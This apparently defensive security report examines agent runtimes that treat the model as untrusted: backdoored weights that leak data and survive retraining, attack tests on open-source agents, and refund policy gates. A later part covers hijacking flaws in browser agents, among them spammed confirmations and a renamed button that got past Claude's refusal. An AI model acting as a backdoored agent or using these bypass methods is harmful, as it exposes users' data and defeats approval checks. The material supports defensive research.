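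If a provider signs, sign-c protects tool calls better than AEGIS because it doesn't depend on the relay's code or hardware. The two designs could work together. AEGIS returns the response text unchanged, so a provider's signature should remain valid as long as the relay forwards it too. A broken enclave would then expose the text but wouldn't let the operator alter a tool call.

Both designs assume an honest provider, and neither stops a harmful tool call that comes from the model itself.

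## Agent runtimes that treat the model as untrusted

A hostile model provider writes the messages it sends, so it can include a harmful tool call without tampering with a message in transit. Neither sign-c nor AEGIS guards against this, so the agent runtime has to stop the call after it arrives and before it runs.

### Hostile providers and backdoored weights

The company that runs the model may be dishonest, or an intruder may control its servers. An honest company can also do harm if someone has planted a backdoor in the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a particular phrase on a web page, appears in the model's input. The user can't tell these situations apart, because in all of them the runtime sends requests and gets back well-formed tool calls, most of them useful.

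Many designs for safer runtimes don't address a compromised model. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) assumes that nobody has compromised the weights or the servers that run them, and *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the weights. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists eight threats, which include poisoned tools and malicious plug-ins but not a hostile model.

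Some checks in these designs still work against a hostile provider. A fixed rule that inspects a tool call gives the same result whether a poisoned email or a backdoor led the model to produce the call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) makes this argument in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, and it seems right. Checks fail when they rely on the suspect model's own judgement.

### Backdoors that survive further training

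Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors in agents to see how much an attacker would need to control. They used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters in τ-Bench, where an agent handles requests from customers of a shop or an airline, and in WebArena, where it works on websites. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send the user's data to an outside server when a trigger appeared, and then carry on with the task.

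In one experiment, the attacker supplied some of the examples a developer used to train the agent. On τ-Bench, adding 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones made the agent leak data in 97.1% of tasks, while adding 40 had no effect. On WebArena, 454 poisoned examples, or 1%, gave a leak rate of 99.1%.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. When the researchers trained backdoored models on clean data only, the agents still leaked data in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and in all WebArena tasks. Those models had been heavily poisoned, in half of the τ-Bench examples and a quarter of the WebArena ones, which is more than most attackers could manage. But a backdoor from only 5% poisoning also survived reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only for completing tasks and so never penalized the leak. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the leak rate barely changed,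 from 99.7% to 99.6%.

An attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often have a large "teacher" model produce training examples for a smaller one, and the researchers placed malicious instructions in the web pages and tool results that the teacher read. After training on the teacher's examples, the smaller model obeyed those instructions in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 91.7% of WebArena tasks, up from 17% and 41% before.

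Four safety models screened the poisoned examples from the first experiment, and none caught more than 8% of them. A tool that monitors a model's internal activity flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and every harmless WebArena task.

These results suggest that a provider could serve backdoored weights without knowing it, and that its customers would see a capable model. They don't show that any commercial provider does so. In these experiments, the leak also depended on a tool that would send data to any address the model supplied, and the runtime determines whether an agent has such a tool.

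### The model as an untrusted user

Operating systems have to run programs for users who might do anything. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply the operating system's approach to agents. In their analogy, the model is the user, the runtime is the kernel (the privileged core that controls access to the machine), and tools are the system calls that programs use to request actions from the kernel. They treat the model as completely untrusted, so the runtime's protections must hold even if an attacker dictates everything the model returns. They trust the machine and assume that the attacker has no direct access to it.

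They looked for nine protections that operating systems use:

- a narrow, fixed interface to the machine
- isolation between processes
- sandboxing
- separate privileges for each application
- network filtering
- memory-safe programming languages
- a small trusted core
- protected logs
- a barrier between data and instructions

The four agents examined are open source, run on the user's own machine, and can work with files, email and calendars. OpenClaw is the original and by far the most popular. IronClaw is a security-focused version written in Rust. Nanobot's core loop is under 6,000 lines of code, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container.

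The researchers then tried 16 attacks, either by sending the agent a chat message or by installing a malicious skill. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that they reset before every test. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded what happened, so the results didn't depend on the agent's report. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

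| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface to the machine | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Process isolation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logging | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

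Pirch and colleagues single out IronClaw, against which only seven attacks succeeded, and credit its security focus and smaller set of features. Seven attacks also succeeded against Nanobot, although three more were applicable to it than to IronClaw. Nanobot's sandbox blocked all five attempts to reach the host, but it is off by default, and the researchers had to enable it. They otherwise kept mostly to recommended settings, reasonably assuming that ordinary users would too. They have told the developers about the weaknesses, so later versions may do better.

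Most of the tests used Qwen3.5, an open model that did as it was told. With GPT-5.5 and the same prompts, only five of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, partly because the model refused. Refusals help against a malicious chat message, but a hostile provider's model wouldn't refuse. The Qwen results are therefore a better guide to this threat, though even they may understate the risk, because a hostile model could look for weaknesses that nobody asked it to exploit.

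### Permission to use a tool

A sandbox limits what a command can reach on the machine, but some of the most harmful actions use tools that the operator deliberately connected, such as a payment service. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents to see whether they check the values in a tool call against a fixed policy before running it. The toolkits were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

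By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe toolkit run tools with the arguments the model supplies. All three let the developer choose which tools the agent has, which has been called capability gating. When a call arrives, LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it, though LangChain usually checks first that the arguments have the right type. The Stripe toolkit lets the operator limit the kinds of action and the access key's permissions, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies.

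Developers can add stricter checks themselves, and LangChain offers a component that asks a person for approval. Mellafe Zuvic's finding is about defaults, and he doesn't claim it is a vulnerability. He couldn't examine the server that Stripe runs remotely, which may check more. But a developer who gives an agent a refund tool and changes nothing else has made the runtime a confused deputy that lets the model decide how much money goes to whom.

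### A refund of $5,000 to a stranger

Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer support. A customer writes that her $40 kettle arrived broken, and the shop wants the agent to use its refund tool to return the $40 to her card. The model provider is hostile, however, and the model returns a call that refunds $5,000 to a stranger's account. A runtime that checks only that the tool is on the agent's list, the amount is a number and the account is correctly formatted will issue the refund.

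Mellafe Zuvic built a policy gate called ScopeGate to check such calls. It has five stages, and no model takes part in the decision:

1. Scope: the operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: each restricted argument, such as the receiving account, must have a value that the operator has approved.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a fixed limit.
4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the runtime must supply a key that identifies the operation, which helps to prevent repeats.
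5. Default deny: the gate blocks any call that hasn't passed every stage, and any call that causes an error.

The refund to the stranger fails at the second stage. If the shop had forgotten to restrict the account, a $200 limit would still stop the call at the third stage.

Approved accounts and a fixed ceiling are a rough substitute for what the shop actually wants, which is to return what this customer paid. With a $200 ceiling, the model could refund $180 for the $40 kettle. A better check compares the call with the order. If *a* is the amount, *p* the receiving account and *o* the order, the runtime allows the refund only if

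$$a \le \mathrm{paid}(o) - \mathrm{refunded}(o) \quad \text{and} \quad p = \mathrm{payer}(o)$$

The runtime should take the order number from the customer's logged-in session, since a hostile model could otherwise name a more expensive order.

| Call from the model | Tool permission only | Approved accounts and a $200 ceiling | Check against the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 to the customer's card | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
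| $5,000 to a stranger's account | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| $180 to the customer's card | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| A second $40 to the customer's card | Allowed | Allowed, unless the payment service spots the repeat | Blocked |
| $40 to a customer who asked only about delivery | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An operator could get most of this from ScopeGate by loading a policy for each conversation, with the customer's card as the only approved account and $40 as the maximum. Mellafe Zuvic requires that the policy stay fixed during a conversation and that nothing in it come from a model, even indirectly. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If the agent also has a tool for editing orders, a hostile model can raise the recorded price to $5,000 and then request a refund that matches the order.

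In his tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that was given the reason for each refusal and tried again. An attacker who controls only the arguments can't add an account to a fixed list, so these results mainly show that the code follows the design. The prepared attacks exposed one mistake in an earlier version, which accepted "NaN" ("not a number") as an amount. Checking whether NaN exceeds the ceiling returns false, so code that makes only this check will accept it.

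### Rules for paths, commands and copied values

A refund has an order to compare it with, but a coding agent's tool calls seldom match a record so neatly. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a runtime called CapScope, in which each permission pairs a type of effect with a test on the arguments:

$$c = (e, \varphi)$$

A permission covers a tool call if the tool has effect *e* and the call's arguments pass the test φ. For reads and writes, φ checks whether the path lies inside the project. CapScope resolves the path before testing it, because a path that looks local can lead outside the project through a link. For commands, CapScope parses the command and compares it with a list. The runtime holds the permissions, so the model can't grant itself new ones.

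Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If the developer's agent may edit project files and run the project's tests, a hostile model can write any code into a test and then run it with a permitted command. Ravindran and Deochake write rules for combinations of actions, such as blocking outside connections after an agent has read sensitive data. Their rules gave the right answer in all 20 of their test scenarios, and accuracy fell substantially when they removed the combination rules. But a coding agent would be nearly useless if it couldn't run anything it had just edited, so the sandbox has to contain the damage in that case.

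*ToolFence* (2026) instead checks where each value came from. A policy can require that a recipient's address appear word for word in the user's request, or that the agent copy it from the result of a particular tool. Such rules work well against invented values and don't depend on the model's explanation. But when a task needs a permission that nobody planned for, ToolFence has a language model decide whether to grant it. If the same hostile provider serves that model, the attacker also controls that decision.

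### Isolation, credentials and outbound connections

Argument checks help little if the agent can bypass them. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the controls on file access run with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming messages. On OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, the agent replaced parts of its own runtime to remove security measures. The policy gate should therefore run in a separate process, under an account that the agent's commands can't modify.

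Sandboxing the commands protects the rest of the machine. In the three agents that used a sandbox, it blocked 13 of 15 attempts to reach the host's files, settings or secrets. A sandbox around the developer's coding agent would stop a hostile tool call from reading the access keys in her home directory or deleting another project. In the two attempts that succeeded, small mistakes exposed IronClaw's configuration and NemoClaw's system prompt.

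Pirch and colleagues use "process isolation" to mean that each tool gets only the data it needs and each user gets a separate session. The four agents have no such isolation, so the output of one tool can influence the next. In every agent they tested, one user could get the agent to reveal another user's secret. At the shop's support desk, separate sessions would keep other customers' addresses out of the model call about the kettle, but the provider could still collect all the sessions on its own servers and combine them.

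A credential in the model's context has already reached the provider. The runtime can avoid this by keeping the key in a separate process, letting the model name only the service, and attaching the key after the policy gate has approved the call. NemoClaw stores credentials where the agent can't read them directly, and attempts to steal them failed. Keeping the key from the agent prevents someone from copying it and using it elsewhere for months, but doesn't stop misuse through the agent itself. NemoClaw still sent messages to strangers when an attacker asked it to, as did the other three.

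Restricting outbound connections stops a command from uploading files to an attacker's server or downloading more code from one. The restriction has to cover every route out. IronClaw limits the addresses that its sandboxed tools can contact, but the researchers still got it to fetch an arbitrary web page. NemoClaw, which filters traffic for the whole container, was the only agent tested that blocked the fetch. But a filter that allows a messaging service's address allows messages to everyone on that service, so the runtime also has to check the recipient.

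A filter on outbound traffic protects less when the provider is hostile, because the runtime must keep its connection to the model open, and that connection leads to the attacker. A hostile model can call a tool to read a confidential file, and the runtime will send back the contents as an ordinary tool result, without contacting any suspicious address. The rule against sending out sensitive data therefore has to apply to tool results as well.

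All these measures assume that the runtime's own code is sound. *AGATE* (2026), a design that ignores a model's claims that an action is safe or approved, lists what it must trust instead, including the code that intercepts tool calls, the storage for policies, and the channel that carries the user's approvals. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that security research has mostly assumed the runtime's code is correct and studied its inputs and outputs. That assumption seems too optimistic, given that OpenClaw had more than 100 published vulnerabilities within its first months.

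### The cost in blocked work

Mellafe Zuvic reports that ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls. Ten calls are far too few to establish how often it refuses legitimate ones, since a gate that blocked a quarter of them would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten. The calls also came from a simple payment task with known accounts, where such a gate works best.

Limiting which tools an agent can see may interfere little with legitimate work. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested a proxy that hides unauthorized tools and refuses calls to them, using 140 legitimate requests for each of three models. The proxy refused no authorized calls. Task success rose from 73.6% to 82.1% with Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 59.3% to 48.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B, apparently because the models chose differently when given a different list of tools.

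Checking values against the user's intentions interferes much more with legitimate tasks. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this. Only 46.7% of legitimate tasks succeeded when it ran without human help, compared with 93.3% when a person could confirm doubtful values. Nearly half the tasks therefore needed someone's attention, and people who get that many questions tend to start approving them without reading. The runtime should at least show the actual amount and recipient in each question, because a hostile model would write a reassuring summary. The results also somewhat overstate the system's performance, since the researchers gave it the correct intent instead of making it infer that intent.

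In a coding test, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* required authorization for the exact change that a tool call would make to a repository. Agents safely completed 231 of 400 tasks, and no unauthorized change got through. In another 61 tasks (15%), the agent proposed a readable action but lacked authorization for its effect. The check may have been right to block some of those actions, so 15% is an upper limit on the legitimate work it blocked. Another 73 tasks failed because the system couldn't parse the agent's output.

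### Harm within the permitted values

No argument check can catch the call in the last row of the refund table. The amount and the card match the order, but the customer never asked for a refund. The shop loses $40, and a hostile model could repeat this for every customer who writes in. A daily limit on refunds would cap the loss, and requiring a recorded complaint would help if the agent can't create the record itself. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* acknowledges a similar gap for messages, where its system doesn't stop harmful content from going to an authorized recipient.

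Code is a harder problem because a harmful patch can look exactly like the work the developer requested. It changes the right file in the right project and may pass the tests, as the patches from Luo and colleagues' hostile relay often did. In the 400-task coding test, 35 authorized changes ran without completing the task. Those were probably mistakes rather than attacks, but they show that the gate checks whether a change is permitted, not whether it is good. The sandbox protects the developer only until she merges the patch and runs it with access to real data. She can have a person or a model from another provider review it first, though the automated detectors in Luo and colleagues' tests missed most such patches.

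The runtime also can't take back anything it has sent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a hosted provider receives prompts, files and metadata, and possibly the traffic between the agent and its tools. The provider can copy all of this without returning any suspicious tool calls. The only defence is to send less, for example by removing customers' names from requests or giving the agent one source file instead of the whole project, but less context will often mean worse answers.

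A company can keep its prompts away from outside providers by running an open model on its own machines. But the weights may contain a backdoor, and some model files can run code as they load, before there is a tool call to check. The company therefore still needs the policy gate it would use for a hosted model, along with a safe file format and a machine without unrestricted internet access.

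## Browser agents taken over by other extensions and by web pages

A runtime that treats its model as untrusted still acts on the user's requests, which other software in the browser can forge. Between December 2025 and May 2026, researchers reported three such flaws in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension (also called Claude for Chrome in the press). In each case, the extension treated a command from a web page or another extension as if it came from the user.

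Claude in Chrome adds a side panel from which Claude can read pages, click, type and move between sites using the user's logins. An attacker who can give it a task therefore doesn't need the user's passwords. The security firm Koi, which found the first flaw, says the extension has over 3 million users.

The companies that found these flaws sell security products, so they have an interest in making browser agents look dangerous. But Anthropic confirmed the first flaw and said it already knew of the second, and a news outlet found the third in the extension's code. The published accounts describe only tests, so they are good evidence that an attacker could have gained access, but not that anyone attacked real users.

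### How a website gives the extension a task

Chrome normally prevents web pages from using an extension's privileged functions. An extension can open a channel by listing the websites that may send it messages, and Chrome gives it the origin of each message. Anthropic used this channel to introduce new users to the product. The claude.ai website could send the extension a prompt, which the extension passed to Claude as if the user had typed it.

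The first two attacks used this message. The extension can tell from a message's origin which page sent it, but not which script in the page. A page can run scripts from the site's owner, the owner's suppliers and any extension with access to the site.

### ShadowPrompt

Koi's ShadowPrompt attack worked on anyone who had a version of the extension older than 1.0.41 and opened a malicious web page. The user didn't have to click anything or install another extension.

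The extension accepted prompts from every subdomain of claude.ai, including one that hosted a CAPTCHA supplied by Arkose Labs. The current version of the CAPTCHA was sound, but the server still offered an older one that accepted messages from any website and displayed their text as raw HTML. This cross-site scripting flaw let an attacker run a script on Anthropic's subdomain. The malicious page loaded the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame, and the attacker's script inside it sent the extension a prompt.

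In its demonstration, Koi stole an access token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have exported the user's chat history or sent emails in the user's name.

Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15, Anthropic released a version that accepts messages only from exactly https://claude.ai. It closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because users of older versions were still exposed through the CAPTCHA. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on February 19, and Koi retested on February 24 and found both problems resolved.

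Either fix would have stopped this attack. Removing the old CAPTCHA also protected people who hadn't updated, and requiring the exact address protects against future script flaws on other subdomains. ShadowPrompt is the only one of the three flaws whose finder has confirmed a complete fix, but any script on claude.ai itself could still send prompts after it.

### ClaudeBleed

LayerX, another security firm, exploited that remaining access with an attack called ClaudeBleed. The attack required the user to have an extension installed that was malicious from the start or became malicious through a later update. LayerX's test extension requested no special permissions and ran a content script on claude.ai.

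Content scripts usually run separately from a page's own scripts, but Chrome also lets an extension run one as part of the page, which LayerX did. The browser correctly reported that the script's messages came from claude.ai, so they passed the check Anthropic had added in January.

LayerX describes this as an attack with "zero permissions", which understates the extension's access. The extension listed no permissions, but it could still read and change claude.ai. An extension that runs only on a newspaper's website, for example, couldn't have carried out the attack.

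LayerX got Claude to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, copy source code from a private GitHub repository, and send an email. In another test, Claude summarized the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address, and deleted the sent message.

Claude asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX could answer through the same channel that carried the prompts. Repeating "Yes, proceed" eventually worked, even when Claude asked for a more specific answer. The extension treated these replies as the user's consent and didn't tie them firmly to the action Claude had described.

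Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing an organization's Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got around this by removing words such as "private" from the page, renaming the "Share" button "Request feedback", and telling Claude to click "Request feedback". This step is less impressive than the others, because changing a button in Google Drive presumably requires a script on the Drive page, and an extension with such a script could press the button itself. But it shows that Claude's refusal depended on labels that an attacker could change.

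### The partial fix for ClaudeBleed

LayerX reported ClaudeBleed on April 27, 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the same issue, and that an upcoming release would remove the code that received the messages. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that code but added an approval step in the side panel for actions such as navigating to a page or interacting with it.

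The new approval step was an improvement because other extensions can't run scripts in the side panel, but LayerX found two ways around it. The step doesn't apply if the user switches from the default mode, "Ask before acting", to "Act without asking", so the original attack still worked in that second mode. A hostile extension could also open a second panel that behaved as if the user had chosen "Act without asking".

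Later in May, Anthropic replaced the free-text prompts with a fixed list of nine tasks, according to The Hacker News (2026). Outside scripts could no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions, but they could still start one of the nine tasks because the patch did not restrict who could make requests (Malwarebytes, *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, 2026).

Accounts conflict on whether ClaudeBleed has been fixed. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, says it has, but describes only the partial fix and how researchers bypassed it. Anthropic told the finders of the third flaw that the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix". Before June 9, Anthropic marked an internal report meant to cover that fix as resolved, yet the third flaw was still in the extension in July. The free-text attack therefore seems to be closed,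 but the underlying problem was still there two months later.

### A click generated by a script

Manifold Security found that another extension could start any of the nine tasks with a fake click. Claude in Chrome has a content script on claude.ai that waits for the user to click an onboarding button, then reads the button's task label and opens the side panel with the matching prompt.

Browsers mark every click to show whether a person or a script produced it, but the content script didn't check the mark. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore create the button and click it. The fake click started a task, but in the default mode the user still had to approve the task in the side panel before Claude read anything.

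Three of the nine tasks are practice exercises. Another three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and the property site Zillow, and the other three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google Doc and its comments. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode, where the task runs without approval.

The 9.6 rating seems high for what Manifold demonstrated. Manifold ran six lines of code in the browser's developer console on claude.ai, and the log showed that the extension had accepted a scripted click. This proves that a script can start a task, but not that an attacker can obtain the emails Claude reads. LayerX had already found that scripts on the page can't see into the side panel. Malwarebytes warns that a rogue extension could make Claude send emails, which goes beyond the Gmail task The Hacker News describes. But TechRadar reports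 that one of the tasks changes sales leads in Salesforce, so an attacker could do harm without seeing any results.

Manifold also found that the side panel starts with its permission checks off if its address contains a certain setting. A red banner warns the user only after the session has begun. In the versions Manifold tested, only the extension itself could create such an address. Anthropic may therefore have closed the outside route that LayerX used in May but kept the setting. If so, a new bug could reopen that route.

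Manifold reported both issues on May 21 against version 1.0.72. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the click problem, and that the extension used the address setting only for tasks the user had told it to run unattended. On July 7, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80. The Hacker News unpacked that version and also found both problems. As of July 14, Anthropic had not issued a patch or responded publicly.

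Manifold proposed a one-line fix that rejects scripted clicks. It would stop the attack as demonstrated, and Anthropic had little reason not to add it. But a hostile script could still place the onboarding button where the user is about to click, and the browser would mark that click as genuine. Starting tasks only from the side panel would prevent both attacks.

### The August release

Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available on all paid plans on August 26, according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供*. The new version can approve actions automatically. Before Claude enters text or opens a new site, a classifier checks whether the action is safe and matches the user's original request. Digital Trends' *Claude can now pull data from your browser tabs* reports that Claude still asks before it makes a purchase or shares personal information.

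The classifier is a sensible defence against prompt injection. If a user asks for a reply to one email and hidden text tells Claude to forward all the others, the forwarding doesn't match the request. Anthropic tested its defences on 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without the extra defences, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Claude Opus 5. With the classifier and a scan for hidden instructions, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Claude Fable 5. The attackers wrote these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so attacks written for the newer models might do better.

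These results don't cover ClaudeBleed or the scripted click, where the attacker forges the request itself. If a fake click starts the Gmail task, the classifier would presumably find that Claude's actions match it. Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets* presents the new check as Anthropic's response to the July reports, but the check doesn't establish who clicked the button.

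Anthropic doesn't seem to have said publicly that it has fixed the click problem, and The Hacker News' July inspection appears to be the last published test. In September, Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security demonstrated BragJack, a group of attacks in which a hostile extension takes over browser agents. He took over five agents, including Claude in Chrome and those in Chrome, Microsoft Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon. The safest assumption is therefore that other extensions can still reach Claude in Chrome. Users can reduce the risk by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions that can change claude.ai.

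### The flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel

Gemini, the assistant Google built into Chrome, had a comparable problem. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension with basic permissions could run its own code in Gemini's side panel. The flaw, CVE-2026-0628, has a severity score of 8.8.

The attack used a Chrome function that lets extensions, such as ad blockers, block or change network requests. Gemini's panel loads the same web application that users can open in an ordinary tab. Chrome intentionally lets extensions alter the application in a tab, where it has no special privileges. In the panel, Chrome gives the application access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. Extensions could alter the application there too, so any code they added got the same access.

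Unit 42's test extension turned on the camera and microphone without asking, read local files and took screenshots of other tabs. The user only had to open Gemini with the extension installed. Unit 42 reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and Google reproduced it and fixed it in early January 2026. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) gives the fixed version as Chrome 143.0.7499.192. It credits the discovery to Weizman, who also used the flaw as the Chrome part of BragJack.

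Google could fix this more cleanly than Anthropic can fix its own problem. Google makes both the browser and the panel, so it can stop extensions from altering what the panel loads. Anthropic can't stop Chrome from running other extensions' scripts on claude.ai, so it can only stop its own extension from acting on what those scripts send.

### Authenticating the sender

The January fix for ShadowPrompt established which site a message came from, but Claude in Chrome also needs to verify who sent it. LayerX recommends doing this with either signed messages between the page and the extension or a list of trusted extensions instead of trusted websites.

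Signed messages would probably not have stopped ClaudeBleed. The hostile script ran as part of the page, so it could have used any signing key available to the page's own scripts. A list of allowed extensions is more reliable because the browser identifies any extension that sends a message under its own name. But a website has no extension identity, so claude.ai could no longer send tasks to the extension.

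That would be a small loss, because the website could ask new users to open the side panel and choose a task there, which takes one more click. Claude in Chrome would then accept tasks only from an interface that pages and other extensions can't control. Anthropic promised something close to this in April, when it said it would remove the message-receiving code, and this still looks like the best solution.

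### Trusting exact hosts

An exact list of trusted hosts would have stopped ShadowPrompt, because the CAPTCHA's subdomain would not have been on it. The list must also be short. Comet's agent accepted commands from several Perplexity addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one. In BragJack, Weizman's extension stopped the test site from redirecting visitors to the main site and added its own script to the test site. The agent then summarized the user's emails and sent the summary to an outside address.

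Each trusted host gives attackers another place to look for a flaw, so a company should remove test sites and hosts that serve suppliers' code from its list of trusted hosts, even if it owns the domain. A short list doesn't help against ClaudeBleed or the scripted click, because both came from the one host that Claude in Chrome has to trust if it takes commands from a website.

### Where the user approves an action

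An approval button protects the user only if other software can't press it. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* shows this in another product, Claude Dispatch, which lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. An ordinary claude.ai session could also send these tasks, so an extension that controlled the site could too.

The user had to be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch on. Weizman's script asked Claude to install a software package. Claude questioned the unfamiliar package but went ahead after another message that appeared to come from the user. Approval requests appeared on the same web page, where the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. The package then opened the computer's calculator, a harmless way to prove that an attacker could run code.

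The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic accepted the flaw as valid in May but closed the report as a duplicate of an issue it had found itself. In October, Anthropic told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. In early November, the help page still said existing users could keep using Dispatch, and the researchers said the flaw was still exploitable. Weizman says the attack could reach a second computer signed in to the same account, but he didn't demonstrate this.

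Approval should therefore take place in an interface that pages and extensions can't script, such as a dialog drawn by the browser. The Gemini flaw shows that putting approval buttons in a side panel isn't enough if extensions can change the code the panel loads. Switching to a less cautious mode should require the same kind of approval, since an attacker who can turn on "Act without asking" doesn't need to forge later approvals. Microsoft has fixed a related weakness in Edge that let Weizman's extension insert a prompt while the agent was switching between its "Think" and "Do" modes, and then restore the agent's ability to act.

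### Tying each approval to one action

LayerX's repeated "Yes, proceed" worked because an approval could count towards whatever Claude was waiting to do. LayerX recommends approvals that cover one specific action and work only once. When the user approves an action *a*, such as sending a particular email to a particular address, the extension could store

$$A = (H(a),\ n,\ t)$$

where *H(a)* is a hash of the action and all its details, *n* is a number that the extension uses only once, and *t* is the time when the approval expires. Before it runs an action *a′*, it checks that

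$$H(a') = H(a), \quad n \text{ is unused}, \quad \text{and the current time is before } t.$$

Suppose the employee approves submitting a $180 hotel claim. A script can't reuse his approval for a second claim or change the amount to $1,800. But if a script can press the approval button, it can approve the $1,800 claim separately, so this rule works only with a protected interface.

The table shows what each rule would have done. In the table, a task sent by a script counts as unauthenticated even if the script runs on a trusted site.

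| Rule | ShadowPrompt | ClaudeBleed | Scripted click | Gemini panel flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the sender | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Little help; the hostile code runs inside the trusted panel |
| Trust only exact hosts | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Collect approval where scripts can't reach it | Blocks actions the user doesn't approve | Blocks them, unless the user has turned approval off | Already in place in the default mode | Could block the camera and files if Chrome asks outside the panel |
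| Tie each approval to one action | No effect; the attack needed no approval | Stops repeated approvals | No effect; the click isn't an approval | No effect; the attack needed no approval |

Tying approval to an action wouldn't by itself have stopped the renamed button in Google Drive. A user who approved "click Request feedback" would have approved the click that shared the file. The approval has to describe the action's effect, such as which file the user is sharing and with whom. The extension can't rely on the page for that description, but the browser could get much of it from the request the click is about to send.

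## Hostile extension updates and service workers

ClaudeBleed needed a hostile extension in the victim's browser, and an automatic update can turn a legitimate extension into a hostile one. In December 2024, an attacker pushed a malicious update to the Chrome extension of Cyberhaven, a data-protection software company. The extension wasn't an AI agent, but it ran in the same browsers as any agents its users had.

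### How Cyberhaven lost control of its extension

Cyberhaven (2024) traces the attack to an email sent to its public support address on December 24. An employee clicked the link in the email and reached a genuine Google page, which asked him to authorize an application called "Privacy Policy Extension". When he agreed, the application gained permission to publish in the Chrome Web Store. His account had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but he received no prompt for a second factor, and the attacker never got his password. *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024), the chief executive's statement, says the attack compromised the employee's "credentials". The distinction between a stolen password and a granted permission matters because changing the password may not cancel the permission.

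The attacker added code to a clean copy of the extension and uploaded it as version 24.10.4, which passed the store's security review. The altered extension service worker fetched a configuration from the attacker's server and made web requests for a new content script. The content script collected data from whichever site the configuration named, which was Facebook on the machines Cyberhaven examined. There it took access tokens, cookies and advertising account details. It also looked for QR codes when the user clicked, which Cyberhaven believes was meant to help the attacker get past login checks.

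Google's current extension rules, Manifest V3, forbid extensions from downloading code after review. A list of target sites isn't code, so an attacker can download a new list to change the target without submitting a new version of the extension. Switching the target from Facebook to a webmail site would have required only a new configuration, as long as the extension already had access to that site.

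Ting reports that the malicious code was active from 1:32 UTC on December 25 to 2:50 UTC on December 26, just over 25 hours. Only browsers that updated the extension during that period received it. Cyberhaven's security team detected the code after about 22 hours and removed it from the store within another hour. It stayed active for about two more hours, probably because browsers that already had the malicious version kept it until the clean one arrived.

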